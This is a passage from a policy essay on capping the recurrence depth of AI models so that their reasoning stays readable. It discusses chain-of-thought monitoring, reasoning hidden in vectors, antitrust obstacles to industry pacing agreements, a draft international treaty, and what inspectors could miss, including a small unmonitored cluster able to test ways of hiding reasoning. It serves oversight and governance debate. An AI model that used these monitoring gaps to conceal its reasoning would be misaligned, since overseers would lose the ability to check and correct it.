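An advantage of a depth limit over a general halt is that companies could still improve their data, training methods and interpretability tools. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. He considers the need to defend against other AI systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness. Under a depth limit, a company could keep building defensive systems as long as those systems reasoned mostly in text.

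### Objections to protecting written reasoning

Joshua Achiam predicts that readable reasoning will eventually fail, and he called coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique about as bad a safety strategy as he could imagine. Yo Shavit replied that researchers, many of them at OpenAI, have measured how well the technique works and how far people can rely on it. Achiam's objection counts more against a law than against a company policy, because a company can change its monitoring in a week, while a legislature may take years to remove an obsolete limit.

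A law could reduce this problem by expiring unless a regulator renewed it. The Frontier Model Forum already attaches a similar condition to its advice on architecture.

Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, doubts that monitoring can keep up, because he expects models to produce 10,000 tokens a second within a few years. Mowshowitz replies that another AI could read at the same speed, and that people don't read most chains of thought in real time today.

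A limit could also cost customers money. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Savings that large seem unlikely against an ordinary model of equal depth, but even modest savings would matter to businesses that already complain about their AI bills.

Kahn mentions another possible benefit, which is that hidden reasoning makes it harder to distil a model, or train a smaller model on its outputs. The US government and American AI companies have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, including by copying their chains of thought. But OpenAI has kept its models' raw reasoning from users since o1-preview, so moving the reasoning into vectors would add less protection than it seems.

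Smaller companies have reason to suspect a rule that the largest ones support. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote on his blog that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes a similar complaint about the White House accord. If Congress turns the accord into law, its signatories will already have the safety teams and board committees it calls for, while open-weight developers and mid-sized competitors will have to build them.

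The cost of calculating a model's depth would exclude hardly anyone. But looping can improve a small model's performance, so a limit on depth could remove one way for a poorer company to catch up. Exempting models below a certain size would protect university researchers, though it might not help a company the size of Cohere.

### Governing methods instead of harms

One can also object to a restriction on principle. A researcher who trains a looped network has not hurt anyone, and the law usually leaves people free to choose their methods and holds them responsible for the harm they cause. The OpenAI employee who posts as roon makes a related complaint, that the safety community forms "thought terminating taboos" about particular methods when people need to preserve the ability to monitor models by whatever means. roon adds that every forward pass already contains computation nobody can read,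 so a ban on hidden reasoning has to draw a line somewhere along a continuum.

One reply is that dangerous research has been restricted before. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite nuclear and chemical weapons, though they concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". The comparison is weak for hidden reasoning because nobody has shown that a looped transformer is dangerous in itself.

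Accounting is a better comparison. A missing ledger harms nobody directly, but the law requires companies to keep accounts because fraud would otherwise be very hard to prove. Dean Ball of OpenAI has compared arguments over Astra's design to arguing online about companies' finances without audited statements. Readable reasoning similarly helps investigators work out why an agent broke into a system. If a company removes that record, a law that punishes only harm becomes harder to enforce.

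This reply justifies restrictions on large models that a company trains or uses. It gives much less support to a ban on publishing research or running small experiments.

### The pacing letter and the lawmakers' framework

Employees of rival laboratories have already agreed on a request to government. In late July 2026, 1,224 of them signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warn that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

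OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Mowshowitz reproduced a count of 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google (1.9%). The percentages understate support among researchers because they are calculated from all staff. Hardly anyone at Elon Musk's AI company appears to have signed.

The letter doesn't mention hidden reasoning, and signing it, as Achiam and roon both did, doesn't imply support for a depth limit. Still, a measure of depth that outsiders could verify would be one of the tools the signatories request, and their choice to work through government would make a later rule easier to enforce.

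In early September, the lawmakers behind the three state frontier AI laws asked the companies to act without waiting for government. Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois proposed a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. The companies would negotiate the framework together, and independent third parties would verify it. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, says it would supplement state, federal and international action.

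A depth limit could fit into such a framework quite easily. The companies could agree on a maximum depth and how to calculate it, and an outside verifier could check each new design. But the lawmakers' proposal gives nobody the power to make a company join, and a company that left would gain the advantage the others had given up.

### Why companies can't simply agree

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A statute on cooperative research offers only partial protection.

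An agreement on depth would be narrower and probably easier to defend, since the companies would still compete on everything else. But they would be promising not to use a design that might make their products cheaper, and a customer could argue that the agreement kept prices high.

Customers have already sued over the wider idea of AI companies agreeing to slow development. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the four companies of coordinating to do this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that four subscribers brought the case as a proposed class action and trace the coordination to a July statement whose wording matches the pacing letter. US law generally protects people who jointly ask the government to act, so the letter alone may be weak evidence.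 The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but object to private companies making the rules.

The companies disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. Amodei wants the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, sees no need for one and says the company has been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. The Indian Express reports that antitrust experts think existing doctrines already allow coordination to prevent catastrophic risk. The experts also cite an earlier government statement allowing companies to share cybersecurity information. Under these doctrines, sharing test results seems much safer than agreeing to give up a design.

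A broad antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, and said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. He called this his personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests the administration shares it.

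Companies could reduce the legal risk by making separate public promises instead of an agreement, as Mowshowitz suggests. For example, OpenAI could promise to stay below a depth of 34,000, and Anthropic could independently decide to do the same. Either company could later drop its promise without the other's consent.

According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a joint standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. If Congress gave an AI standards body similar authority, a depth limit would no longer depend on a private agreement between competitors.

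### What each government could do

A federal regulator could deal with most of the frontier laboratories at once. The FRONTIER Act would create such a regulator with some of the necessary powers, but Congress hasn't passed it. Under the White House accord, the six signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But the accord doesn't change antitrust law.

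Public opinion might change the administration's position, but the evidence of what the public wants is indirect. The November exit poll measured how much AI and data centres influenced people's votes, not whether they wanted limits on how models reason. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. The signatures show that a prohibition has committed supporters, but not whether most people agree with them.

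The EU already has a regulator with enforcement powers. It would be a small step to revise its code to ask for depth as well as losses of readability. For a ban, the Commission would have to make a legal case under the AI Act, or lawmakers would have to amend the Act. Either way, a company could keep an over-limit model for internal use in the United States.

China would have reason to distrust a limit written by American companies. In his essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also explicitly sought to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. According to Tom's Hardware, the state newspaper China Daily objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The objection is not a formal negotiating position, and according to Galetti, US and Chinese officials met in September to discuss a channel for raising concerns about AI.

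A depth limit might be easier to negotiate than a general slowdown, because it need not lock in anyone's lead. In Sheffield and colleagues' sample, which included models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, no open-weight model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000. A limit of 34,000 would therefore not restrict those companies at present.

Open-weight models are the easiest to inspect, because anyone can calculate their depth from the published design, but the hardest to control after release. Someone who downloads a looped model can run more loops than its maker intended, and no authority can recall every copy. A rule for these models would need to cover the greatest depth at which they work well, not just the setting their makers recommend. The US or the EU could stop cloud companies from hosting a model above the limit, but could not stop someone in another country from running it.

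### A draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented a far more ambitious plan at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

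The agreement would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper threshold is very low. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations, and training every model covered by the three state laws took more than 100 times as many.

Limits on computing would gradually stop working if algorithms continued to improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could do with 10²² operations what takes 10²⁴ today in

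ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years,

and they would no longer need anyone's approval. A single invention can also cause a sudden jump. The transformer itself reduced the computing required by an estimated factor of 7.2.

The agreement would therefore also restrict research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. In monitored training runs, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, such as those on a published list. A developer could use looping or reasoning in vectors only if the list included it. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

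Critics worry that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. As safeguards, they propose narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. A depth limit would need far less surveillance than their plan, since it would restrict one feature of large models and leave most research unrestricted.

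They also concede that neither government is worried enough to sign, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. For example, the two countries could regularly exchange depth figures.

### What inspectors could see

The draft agreement relies on several kinds of evidence because each one misses something. The same is true of a depth limit.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
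|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity use | The location and rough size of a large training run | The architecture, since the same chips can train a readable or an unreadable model |
| Code and training records | The number of loops, and whether vectors return to the start of the network | Code that the company didn't show, or a setting it changed later |
| Staff interviews | Secret projects, and differences between the filed design and the real one | Anything the interviewer didn't think to ask |
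| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | A violation that nobody inside recognises or wants to report |

The draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, all 16 could complete a training run of 10²² operations in about 18 days, but would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴. A small team could therefore test a new way of hiding reasoning without attracting attention, but couldn't use it to train a frontier model.

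What inspectors can learn depends heavily on what they may ask, as METR found when it prepared a report on the risk of companies losing control of their models. According to a METR staff member writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to that risk, and couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors.

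OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta told METR that they did not use architectures that let models think in "neuralese". A company could give that answer honestly while using a looped design, because a looped model still outputs tokens. A regulator would need to ask how many times each layer runs and check the answer against the code.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly, would remove this problem with "total research transparency". Nearly everything a company's researchers could see, including training code and architecture, would be public. Planned Obsolescence argues that competitors' researchers would then make especially good inspectors, since they know enough to recognise a violation and have a reason to report it.

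Full transparency would cost companies valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Achiam has also warned that publishing frontier methods helps other developers acquire the same abilities. If a company had found a cheap way to make models reason in vectors, full transparency would expose the violation, but every competitor would also learn how to do it. Confidential inspections would avoid this, but the public would have to trust the inspectors.
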